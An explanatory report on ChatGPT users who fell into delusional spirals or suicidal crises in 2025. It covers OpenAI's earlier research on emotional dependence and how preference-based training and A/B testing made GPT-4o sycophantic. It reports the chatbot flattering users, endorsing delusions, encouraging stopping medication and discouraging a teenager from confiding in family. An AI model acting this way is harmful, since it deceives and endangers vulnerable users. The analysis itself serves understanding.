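# OpenAI's internal response to ChatGPT users in delusional and suicidal crises

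## What happened to some ChatGPT users in 2025, and how is it known?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. OpenAI, a company that began as a non-profit in 2015, released it in late 2022, and by the autumn of 2025 some 800 million people used it every week. Many treated it as a better search engine, but during 2025 some users had long conversations in which it endorsed false and increasingly grand beliefs, and others discussed suicide with it for weeks. OpenAI's staff had to work out what was happening to these people while the company was also trying to make ChatGPT more popular.

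The best-known cases come from The New York Times. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a young mother in Maine who read in ChatGPT's replies that she could talk to spirits in another dimension, and an accountant in New York City who read that he was living inside a computer simulation. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, came to think that he had invented a formula that could break the internet, and the chatbot's advice was to warn national security agencies. Hill had already told the accountant's story in June 2025. According to the extract published by Longreads, the accountant, a Mr Torres, spent a week convinced that he was trapped in a false universe, stopped taking two medicines on the chatbot's instructions and cut ties with friends and family.

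The users who discussed suicide are a separate group, and many of them held no strange beliefs. The most widely reported case is that of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had signed up for help with schoolwork. He began to talk with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. They had little in common besides using ChatGPT. The count is a minimum because it covers only the cases the reporters learned of. WBUR's *AI chatbots are a growing part of our lives* (2025) noted that people who had been through such episodes were contacting journalists and experts themselves. Nobody knows how many others stayed silent. Dividing 50 by ChatGPT's 800 million users would not give a meaningful rate, because the count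 leaves out everyone who never contacted a newspaper and may include people who would have fallen ill whatever software they used.

The count also doesn't establish cause. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston who specialises in psychosis, warned in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that press reports may lack medical context, such as a family history of schizophrenia. The claim that the accountant had no history of mental illness that might explain the break comes from him and his mother.

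Other tallies cannot be added to the Times's because the same people appear in newspaper reports, support-group files and research. The Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helped to start, had compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by February 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima reprinted as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*. The Logic, a Canadian news site, reports that the group has helped 357 people and referred 12 of the 19 users whose chat logs Stanford researchers studied.

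Clinical evidence is thinner, though it avoids some of these problems. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) cites a Danish review of psychiatric notes that found 38 patients with documented harm from chatbot use, most commonly delusions, suicidality and self-harm. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to the Times for a later article. One of them, a Vanderbilt University psychologist, reported seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after sustained conversations with AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). Torous expected a wave of such patients at his own clinic, but it never came. These observations are compatible if the problem is real but uncommon enough for many clinics to miss. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users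 show possible signs of psychosis or mania is a different kind of measure, because it is based on the text of conversations rather than clinical examinations.

### The model, and the words for what went wrong

Most of the complaints concern GPT-4o, one of the trained systems, called models, that generate ChatGPT's replies. It was the default model from May 2024 until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Paying customers could still select GPT-4o until 13 February 2026.

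By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o that changed its personality and helpfulness, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved new post-training, in which engineers use example answers and ratings to shape the manner of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. Part of the rating came from "user signals", such as thumbs-up clicks and choices between two replies.

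Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user even when the user is wrong or at risk. Some of it was harmless, as when a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI's definition also included "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* repeats a more serious exchange from users' reports, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

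Before releasing a new version of ChatGPT to everyone, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which gives different groups of users different versions and compares what they do. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. In April 2025 the winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told the Times. Such a test can show that people enjoy a version and return to it, but not whether they return because they are satisfied or because the chatbot has become the only one that agrees with them. OpenAI later conceded that its tests had lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy in enough detail. HH was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days and went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG.

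A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief until the user is very confident in it. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a typical course in which a person starts using the chatbot for work or study, finds it helpful, and moves on to personal or philosophical subjects. The person then tries out an unusual idea. The chatbot endorses it and adds plausible details, some of them invented, and the conversation continues from the expanded version. A friend would eventually object or get tired. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) mentions one man with no previous mental illness whose conversations totaled more than 300 hours.

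The Stanford chat logs show the scale of these exchanges most clearly. Augustin and colleagues report that the 19 users' records held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and that the researchers found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbot's messages. The logs are better evidence of what the chatbot wrote than users' memories are. But they come from people whose conversations had already gone badly, most of them recruited through a support group, so they show what a spiral looks like but can't be used to estimate how often one occurs.

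Newspapers and many doctors call all this "AI psychosis", but the phrase is not a diagnosis. Psychosis is a group of symptoms that can accompany several illnesses. The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* defines it as a clinically significant distortion of reality, marked mainly by delusions or hallucinations. The reported chatbot cases fit this definition only partly, because they consist mostly of delusions, with far fewer accounts of hallucinations or disordered thought. For that reason, James MacCabe of the Department of Psychosis Studies at King's College London told Wired that psychosis was "a misnomer" and that he preferred "AI delusional disorder". The mailing-list post *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder* quotes the remark.

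Torous complains instead that people apply the label whenever AI is involved at all. Someone developing schizophrenia who decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers would probably have developed the illness without it. A person with no history of illness who loses touch with reality after weeks of chatting is a different case, which he thinks is very rare. People also use the terms for unhealthy emotional attachments, as Michigan Public (2026) explained in a report on the Human Line group. "Delusional spiral" is the safer term because it describes an exchange without implying that the person is ill.

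### Timeline

In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received puzzling emails from users about their conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing HH on 25 April and began rolling it back on 28 April. In August, it made GPT-5 the default model, and Raine's parents sued the company. It updated GPT-5 in October to recognise distress better. Seven more plaintiffs sued in November, and the Times published its investigation the same month. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. Florida became the first state to sue in June 2026, and eight others followed on 14 October, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

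### The sources and their limits

Almost everything known about the argument inside OpenAI comes from journalists. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's November 2025 newspaper article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some spoke with the company's approval and had been working to make ChatGPT safer, so they knew the work well and had a reason to present it favorably. Others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, so readers cannot judge what they could have seen or whether they had a grievance.

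The reporters usually indicate what a claim is based on. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, is on record about the March emails, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, about the company's use of audience figures. The account of HH's test results comes from four unnamed employees. The remark that HH "felt off" to Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, comes from one unnamed member of that team. That would be weak support on its own, but OpenAI had written six months earlier that some of its expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off.

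OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss that problem. Both statements could be true if the discussion was never included in the formal test results, but the published evidence doesn't show whether it was.

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI on its articles without permission, and 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), a Japanese website that tracks corporate controversies, lists the case as ongoing. The newspaper therefore has a financial interest in a dispute with the company it is investigating, and its claims are more credible when another source confirms them. The lawsuit is unrelated to users in crisis, and it is not evidence that the reporting is wrong.

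The Wall Street Journal has the opposite relationship with OpenAI, since its owner, News Corp, licenses content to the company. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) is the Journal's main contribution. The December 2025 article starts from Altman's "code red" of that month and describes a choice to pursue mass popularity through ChatGPT ahead of more speculative research. It is more about the company's priorities than about what happened to individual users. The Journal's February 2026 article on the end of GPT-4o relies on unnamed people involved in training the model or briefed on the decision to retire it.

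Both newspapers report that OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on what users liked, and that the March version it returned to was still sycophantic. Bias is unlikely to explain this agreement, because the papers' commercial interests differ. Shared sources are a more likely explanation, since both papers could have spoken to the same few employees.

OpenAI's own posts are the best evidence for dates, procedures, and admissions that reflect badly on the company. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the April update, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer post on 2 May 2025, OpenAI said it had weighed testers' doubts against good test results and released the update, a decision it now considered "the wrong call". A company has little reason to invent such an admission. The posts deserve more caution on how well OpenAI's remedies work, because the company chooses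 the measurements and holds the data. They also give the company's agreed version of events, without names and with little about who disagreed with whom. For instance, the 2 May post described the restored version of GPT-4o as "more balanced", although Altman had written on X that the last couple of updates, which included that version, were too sycophantic.

Court complaints are the most detailed sources on individual users, but also the most one-sided. In the seven filed in November 2025, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. This remains an allegation until documents or testimony support it. Jay Edelson, who represents some of the plaintiffs, made another unproven claim when he told the Journal that OpenAI "had knowledge that their chatbot was killing people". The March emails show that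 OpenAI's leaders knew of strange conversations, but establishing that they knew of deaths would require dated internal records.

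## What had OpenAI learned about emotional dependence before the 2025 cases?

OpenAI's employees had been arguing about people's attachment to chatbots since 2020, two years before the company released ChatGPT. At that time, OpenAI sold access to an earlier language model, GPT-3, through an API, which let other companies' software send text to the model and receive its replies. One early customer was Luka, whose app Replika lets users create an AI friend. Replika ran on a version of GPT-3 with extra training, according to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*.

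### The dispute over Replika

Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their Replikas and that sexual conversations were common. The app boomed during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to look at it more closely. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, remembered that when Replika started charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they relied on their companions to cope with depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings.

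Gretchen Krueger, an OpenAI policy researcher, worried that people were trusting GPT-3 at vulnerable moments although nobody had trained it to provide therapy. She tested it with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes answered with disturbing, detailed guidance. The Times does not report how often this happened.

Staff argued in memos and on Slack about companionship and emotional manipulation. Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while some held that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The second group had a reasonable case, because Replika's users had told Luka that romantic conversations eased their loneliness and sadness, and some wrote that their mental health suffered when the app stopped responding to erotic messages in early 2023. But those complaints also support Krueger's view, because they show how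 dependent some people had become on software that a company could change overnight.

OpenAI was poorly equipped to settle the matter. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a May 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Adler said that the company had no content policy when he joined in December 2020 and that its filter for unwanted text was very inaccurate. He also said that when a rival allowed some use without a safeguard, OpenAI considered that in deciding whether to allow it too.

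Replika eventually stopped using OpenAI's models, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using them for "adult content". Replika may not have been the main reason for the ban. In a Times essay that the Indian news site DT Next condensed as *Moral hazard*, Adler traces it to a text-based role-playing game whose stories often became sexual fantasies, some of them involving children. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as "explicitly lewd". The description fits AI Dungeon, a game built on OpenAI's technology, which Simonite (2021) had covered that May in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*. It is also uncertain whether OpenAI pushed Replika out. Luka said it had changed models to add features faster and control the output better, and The Decoder mentions OpenAI's content rules only as another possible reason.

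According to Adler, the real concern behind the ban was how attached users became to chatbots, and the danger of volatile sexual exchanges for people who were already struggling. OpenAI banned the erotica because it had no tools to manage it safely. The rule therefore left non-sexual attachment alone, and attachment of that kind would reappear in ChatGPT. (In October 2025 Altman announced that verified adults would be allowed erotic content after all.)

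Researchers outside OpenAI had also seen the problem. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, 2022) examined mental health harms from emotional dependence on Replika, which by then had more than 10 million users.

### Bing and voice mode

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot made threats, and it told a Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke answers in a tone it did not intend, and that it had not "fully" envisioned people using the chatbot for social entertainment. It then limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’*. Microsoft was more worried about the chatbot's behaviour than about users' health,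 but it had publicly identified long conversations as a hazard two years before the delusional spirals of 2025. The episode restarted discussion inside OpenAI of how a model might manipulate people if it behaved in ways its makers did not intend.

The next warning came from people testing GPT-4o for OpenAI. In May 2024 the company presented advanced voice mode, in which ChatGPT spoke with sighs and pauses for breath. It became so flirtatious during a livestreamed demonstration that OpenAI cut the sound. More than 100 outside testers tried GPT-4o between March and June, and OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), lists anthropomorphism, or treating software as human, among the risks they examined. Some testers grew fond of the model. TechRadar's *OpenAI is worried that ChatGPT-4o users are developing feelings for the chatbot* quotes the report's example of a user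 who told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI also warned in the report that a chatbot which completes tasks and remembers personal details could create "over-reliance and dependence", a passage reproduced in AllSides' *This is our last day together* (2024).

### The study with MIT

Voice mode led OpenAI to study its users' emotional attachment for the first time. Some of its safety researchers worked with a team at the MIT Media Lab, and together they published two papers on 21 March 2025, the month Altman received the strange emails. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) analysed how people used the platform. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reported a randomised trial.

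The platform research compared two groups of people who used advanced voice mode. "Power users" had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the feature on at least one day, and the control group was a random sample of the rest. In November 2024 the researchers offered both groups an 11-question survey and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users. The two groups gave similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group thought of it as a friend. The replies may not represent voice users in general, because people chose whether to answer and the survey appeared only on the website, although voice mode had started on phones.

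To find out what people talked about, Phang and colleagues built 25 classifiers, called EmoClassifiersV1. Each is a written question about a conversation. A language model reads the conversation and answers, so no employee has to. Five broad questions cover signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. If the model answers yes to any of these, it then answers the related narrower questions, of which there are 20. Twelve concern the user's messages (does the user seek support, or seem distressed when the chatbot is unavailable?), six concern the chatbot's messages (does it use a pet name such as "honey"?), and two concern an exchange between them. Skipping the narrow questions when all the related broad answers are no makes it practical to check millions of conversations.

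The classifiers mark a whole conversation if a single message matches, so long conversations produce more false alarms. The researchers also checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples. But they published the wording of the questions, which allowed an outside researcher to run the classifiers on one user's chats later in 2025.

The researchers made about 36 million such classifications over more than 3 million conversations. Power users' conversations had more emotional content on every measure, and pet names appeared more than twice as often. But most power users rarely or never triggered most classifiers. Among the roughly 6,000 who wrote mainly in English, the emotional conversations were concentrated in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they made up over half of all conversations. A platform-wide average would hide these users almost completely.

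### What the trial measured

The trial recruited 2,539 adults, and 981 completed it. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each pairing a mode of conversation with a type of daily topic. The mode was text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive "engaging" voice. The topic was personal (such as what the participant was most grateful for), non-personal (such as how historical events shaped technology), or left open.

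Participants filled in standard questionnaires on loneliness, time with friends and family, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts a person's life. The table gives regression coefficients, which estimate how much the final score changes with one factor when the starting score and the other factors stay the same. A dash means that Fang and colleagues highlighted no difference for that comparison.

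| Outcome (scale) | Average at first measurement | More daily time | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 2.22 | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | 3.23 | −0.05 | – | +0.03 (p = 0.09) | – |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | 1.45 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
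| Problematic use (1–5) | 1.20 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

Every effect in the table except the one marked with a p-value is statistically significant, but the differences between voice and text are small. The Times's summary that voice mode "didn't make a difference" is a simplification. Voice users did slightly better than text users who spent the same length of time on ChatGPT, but the advantage faded with longer use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. Time spent on ChatGPT predicted these problems better than voice did, contrary to the belief that had prompted the research, that a warm, human-sounding voice was the main danger. The tenth of participants who used ChatGPT the most socialised less by the end and became more dependent on it.

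### Why heavy use and loneliness are hard to untangle

The researchers assigned each participant a voice and topic at random, but they didn't control how long anyone talked after the first five minutes. Heavy use might make people lonely by taking up time they would have spent with friends. Lonely people might also talk to a chatbot more because they have fewer friends. Or something else, such as a breakup, might cause both loneliness and heavy use. Adjusting for loneliness at the start removes some of this uncertainty but can't account for a breakup in the second week.

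Phang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. People who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (−0.09), and heavier users' social lives tended to shrink (−0.217). The least sociable people still improved a little on average (−0.069), although the first two correlations might suggest they would get worse. The likely explanation is regression to the mean, in which people who score unusually low on one questionnaire tend to score closer to average on the next, whatever they do in between. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how people's social lives changed.

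The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain why participants as a whole ended up slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable. Phang told Platformer, in *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, that the results were "correlations from a preliminary study". Platformer took them to suggest that lonely people seek out chatbots, which is plausible, but the data can't establish that direction of causation either.

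### The proposal to suggest breaks

The safety researchers got the idea from the work that ChatGPT should nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. They told the Times they weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it. Some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed, according to three employees the Times did not name. The idea then lapsed until reports emerged of how severely some users had been affected. OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025, more than four months after the papers came out.

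The colleagues' doubts had some basis. More than 60% of the people recruited did not complete the trial, and those who did may have differed from the rest. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, far shorter than the sessions the researchers wanted to interrupt. The sample was also too small to detect rare harms. OpenAI later estimated a rate of 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania, at which a group of 981 would be expected to include fewer than one affected person. Nobody in the trial received a break reminder, so it couldn't show whether one would help.

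These are good reasons not to claim that ChatGPT makes people lonely, but weaker ones for leaving out a reminder that users can dismiss. OpenAI could have A/B tested a reminder and withdrawn it if it didn't help. Platformer recommended similar nudges within days of the papers' release. The Times doesn't report that anyone formally rejected the proposal. It seems to have failed because its supporters were hesitant and no one in charge of the product took it up.

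### Was the harm foreseen?

Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Kwon, the strategy chief, said the March 2025 emails had alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before." They may be talking about different harms, so both could be right. Krueger was speaking after the event, and the memos that would show exactly what she predicted are not public.

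Her claim is strongest for emotional dependence. Staff debated it in 2020 and 2021, Adler says it was the reason for the ban on erotica, and OpenAI published a warning about it in August 2024. By March 2025 the company also had figures showing that the heaviest users reported the most dependence, though it didn't know why.

She also has a good case on dangerous answers to people thinking about suicide, since her own tests had produced them. The danger remained even though she had tested GPT-3, a cruder model, and OpenAI had since trained its models to behave more safely. ChatGPT repeatedly suggested a crisis line to Adam Raine, but the Times reports that it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him harmful information in his final conversation. The MIT research could not have shown how teenagers were faring. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional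 well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) states that both studies excluded anyone who reported being under 18.

Some of the factors behind delusional spirals were already known. A researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Bing's chatbot had gone wrong in a long conversation. But the published accounts of OpenAI's debates before March 2025 do not show anyone predicting that ChatGPT would persuade people that they had made world-changing discoveries or were living in a simulation. The trial's four questionnaires did not cover false beliefs, and neither did the five broad questions used to decide which conversations the classifiers would examine further. The researchers were looking for people who had grown too fond of ChatGPT, so they might have missed a user who was calmly working with it on an imaginary mathematical breakthrough.

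## Why did ChatGPT become so agreeable, and why was the April 2025 update released?

OpenAI's training made ChatGPT very ready to agree with its users. During post-training, the company rewarded GPT-4o for replies that users liked, and by the spring of 2025 it was also using their reactions to decide which new version to release. Users' taste for flattery could therefore influence both how the chatbot was trained and which version was released. The MIT study did not examine this training.

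### How users' choices become training data

OpenAI described two stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good replies that people or existing models wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

The score combines several "reward signals". Some reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, or whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Others reflect whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal affects how the final model behaves.

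A computer can check a sum, but no user is on hand to judge the huge number of replies a model writes during training. Developers usually get round this with a reward model, a second program that predicts which reply a user would have preferred. They start by showing users two replies to the same message and recording which one each user picks. The reward model gives every reply a score, r, and its own training adjusts the scores until they predict the recorded choices as well as possible. The standard formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is

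P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The predicted chance that a user will choose one reply over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance. A reply that scores 1 point higher has about a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has about an 88% chance. Once the reward model predicts users' choices well, engineers train the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

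The reward model has no access to users' reasons, so choosing a reply because it is accurate looks the same as choosing it because it praises a business plan. The final step can also exaggerate a mild preference. If the flattering reply scores 0.5 higher, about 62% of users would choose it. A chatbot that imitated those choices would flatter about 62% of the time, but one that has learned to maximise its score may flatter nearly always. Developers commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

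*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought that sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. ChatGPT's side-by-side comparisons ask users to judge answers to their own prompts. Users may have a stake in the answer that a stranger would not, like a novelist comparing two reviews of their own novel. A preference for agreement can persist even when the facts are clear. Georgetown Law cites 2023 research in which Anthropic, a rival AI company, used 266 common misconceptions to test models that predict human preferences. The models often favoured a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception over an accurate one.

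A thumbs-up or thumbs-down click rates a single reply rather than comparing it with another. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these clicks directly, which he considers unusual but feasible. He suspects the two buttons aren't equally informative. People press thumbs-down when an answer frustrates them, but it is harder to say who regularly presses thumbs-up, or why.

### What staff called LUPO

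People who worked on GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal anonymously that it depended heavily on users' choices from the start. Schechner and colleagues report that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two replies millions of times a day, and that staff turned the results into a training signal. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. One of them explained that it meant training a language model "to copy the users" in these comparisons, and that engineers could then put this model into their algorithm and "max out the score".

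Before GPT-4o's release in May 2024, versions with a lot of this training were hardly better than others on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. OpenAI also placed an anonymous version on LM Arena, a public website where visitors give two models the same question and vote for the better answer. It did far better there than staff had expected. But LM Arena's votes are the same kind of data as the choices LUPO used to train the model, so the site was not a fully independent test.

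The method also seemed to bring people back to ChatGPT. Employees could track GPT-4o's contribution to daily active users on internal dashboards, and the company promoted the figures at staff meetings and on Slack. One person who had worked on the model told the Journal that the increase was "like a 'wow' bump", but the article gives no number. Daily user counts also rise with new features and publicity, so a dashboard can't show how much of the growth came from LUPO.

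The same anonymous people said some employees had warned early on that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but GPT-4o's popularity led engineers to keep using them in later updates. The Journal doesn't report who gave the warnings or what kind of danger they had in mind. Once a warning has come true, people may also remember it as clearer than it was. A dated memo or Slack message would be much stronger evidence.

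Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, has offered another explanation. According to The Decoder, he said ChatGPT learned to flatter because users were extremely sensitive to honest descriptions of their personalities, and that a separate, franker model would have cost too much to run. Parakhin was describing another company's decision, so his account carries less weight than those of people who trained GPT-4o, but it could be partly right. A user who doesn't want to read that he is insecure will choose the other reply, and LUPO would pass that choice on to the model.

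### How a small change in weights can reverse the result

Training on user signals doesn't have to produce a flatterer. Much depends on how heavily they count, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model could write either a flattering reply or a candid one. Experts and users each score both replies, and

total score = expert score + w × user score

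where w is the weight of the users' opinion.

| Reply (all numbers invented) | Expert score | User score | Total at w = 1 | Total at w = 1.2 | Total at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.55 |

The candid reply scores higher than the flattering one at w = 1 but lower at w = 1.5. The order changes at w = 1.2, where 0.2 + w equals 0.8 + 0.5w. The ratings of both replies stay the same throughout, including the experts' low rating of the flattering one. In real training the shift would be more gradual, because the order would change at a different value of w for each prompt.

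Two changes that are harmless separately can also do damage together. Suppose w starts at 1 and engineers test two improvements that each raise it by 0.15. The candid reply still wins with either one alone, when w is 1.15, but loses with both, when w is 1.3.

OpenAI's explanation of the April update is similar. The company had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, improvements to memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". This weakening corresponds to a higher w in the invented example.

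Lambert adds that when a model trains on several rewards at once, reinforcement learning tends to optimize for whichever is easiest to get. For example, praise is easier to produce than a correct proof.

### How OpenAI chose HH

Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, which it later bought, to track how often people used the chatbot. This was controversial among OpenAI's researchers, who were used to judging a project by whether it impressed people. Turley recalled them asking why it would matter if anyone used it. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing a new update to GPT-4o, the rate at which users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

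Return rates are a sensible thing to look at because people may give a pleasant but useless answer a thumbs-up, but they will probably abandon a tool that keeps failing them. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, made this argument when she said that returning users show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Counting returns is also better than counting minutes, which would favour a chatbot that took an hour to do a five-minute job. But someone who asks for a recipe every evening and someone who works on an imaginary theory all night each count as one daily user, and the second may return more reliably.

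For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, hoping to improve its science, coding and less definite qualities such as intuition. They chose the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested those with some users. Users preferred the version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, but the Times doesn't report how many people took part or how large HH's lead was.

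HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced model designers talk to a new version and judge how it feels to use. The Model Behavior team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and too extravagant in validating the user. OpenAI describes the concerns more mildly, saying that some of its testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The table lists the checks that OpenAI described and HH's known results.

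| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates, according to the Times |
| Expert testing | How the model behaved in conversation | "Slightly off", according to some testers |
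| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use | Users liked it and returned more often |
| Sycophancy evaluation | OpenAI had none in its launch process | None |

The safety evaluations could stop a release, but they mostly tested for deliberate misuse, and a user who sincerely believes he is a prophet isn't misusing the model. OpenAI did test answers to questions about suicide, but a model might handle those well and still encourage a delusion. The company was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring (copying a user's manner or views). Its launch checks did not yet cover either, although it had published the MIT study five weeks before.

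OpenAI released HH despite the testers' doubts, and neither the company nor the Times has named the person who gave final approval. Turley was overseeing the update, but that doesn't show he made the decision alone or over the team's objections. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's brief listed the approval process and who was accountable for it among its open questions.

As background to the release, the brief also cites departures from OpenAI's safety teams and a Financial Times report that the company had sharply cut the time and resources for safety testing. Those cuts might have made a careless launch more likely, but they do not explain the decision to launch HH very well, because testers had noticed something wrong with it before its release.

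### The case for trusting the A/B test

OpenAI had good reasons to give the test more weight than the testers. A few model designers may dislike a change that most users would welcome, and the Model Behavior team had spent years shaping the voice that HH altered. Lambert thinks people at leading AI companies often use carefully written prompts or special versions of a model, so they can miss what an ordinary user sees. A large random sample of users avoids this problem. If a vote split evenly, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points with 100,000 people and about 31 points with ten testers.

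Slightly odd models are also common, and it is hard to say exactly what is odd about them, so a company that stopped for every vague complaint would release very little. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements before the release. Most looked strong, and the main evidence against releasing the model was a feeling that something was odd. He points out that researchers make progress by improving measurable scores and learn to distrust their gut reactions.

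### Three and a half days

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman wrote on X that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality", but the company later said it hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

Users started to complain immediately. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot posted by a user who told ChatGPT they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", to which it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." The article also describes a lighter exchange, in which the author Tim Urban asked for feedback on some chapters and came away feeling like Mark Twain. An important difference between the two users is that Urban recognised the praise as excessive and so could laugh at it.

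By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Engineers can rewrite these without retraining the model, so this was the quickest way to reduce the flattery. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it was trying not to cause new faults.

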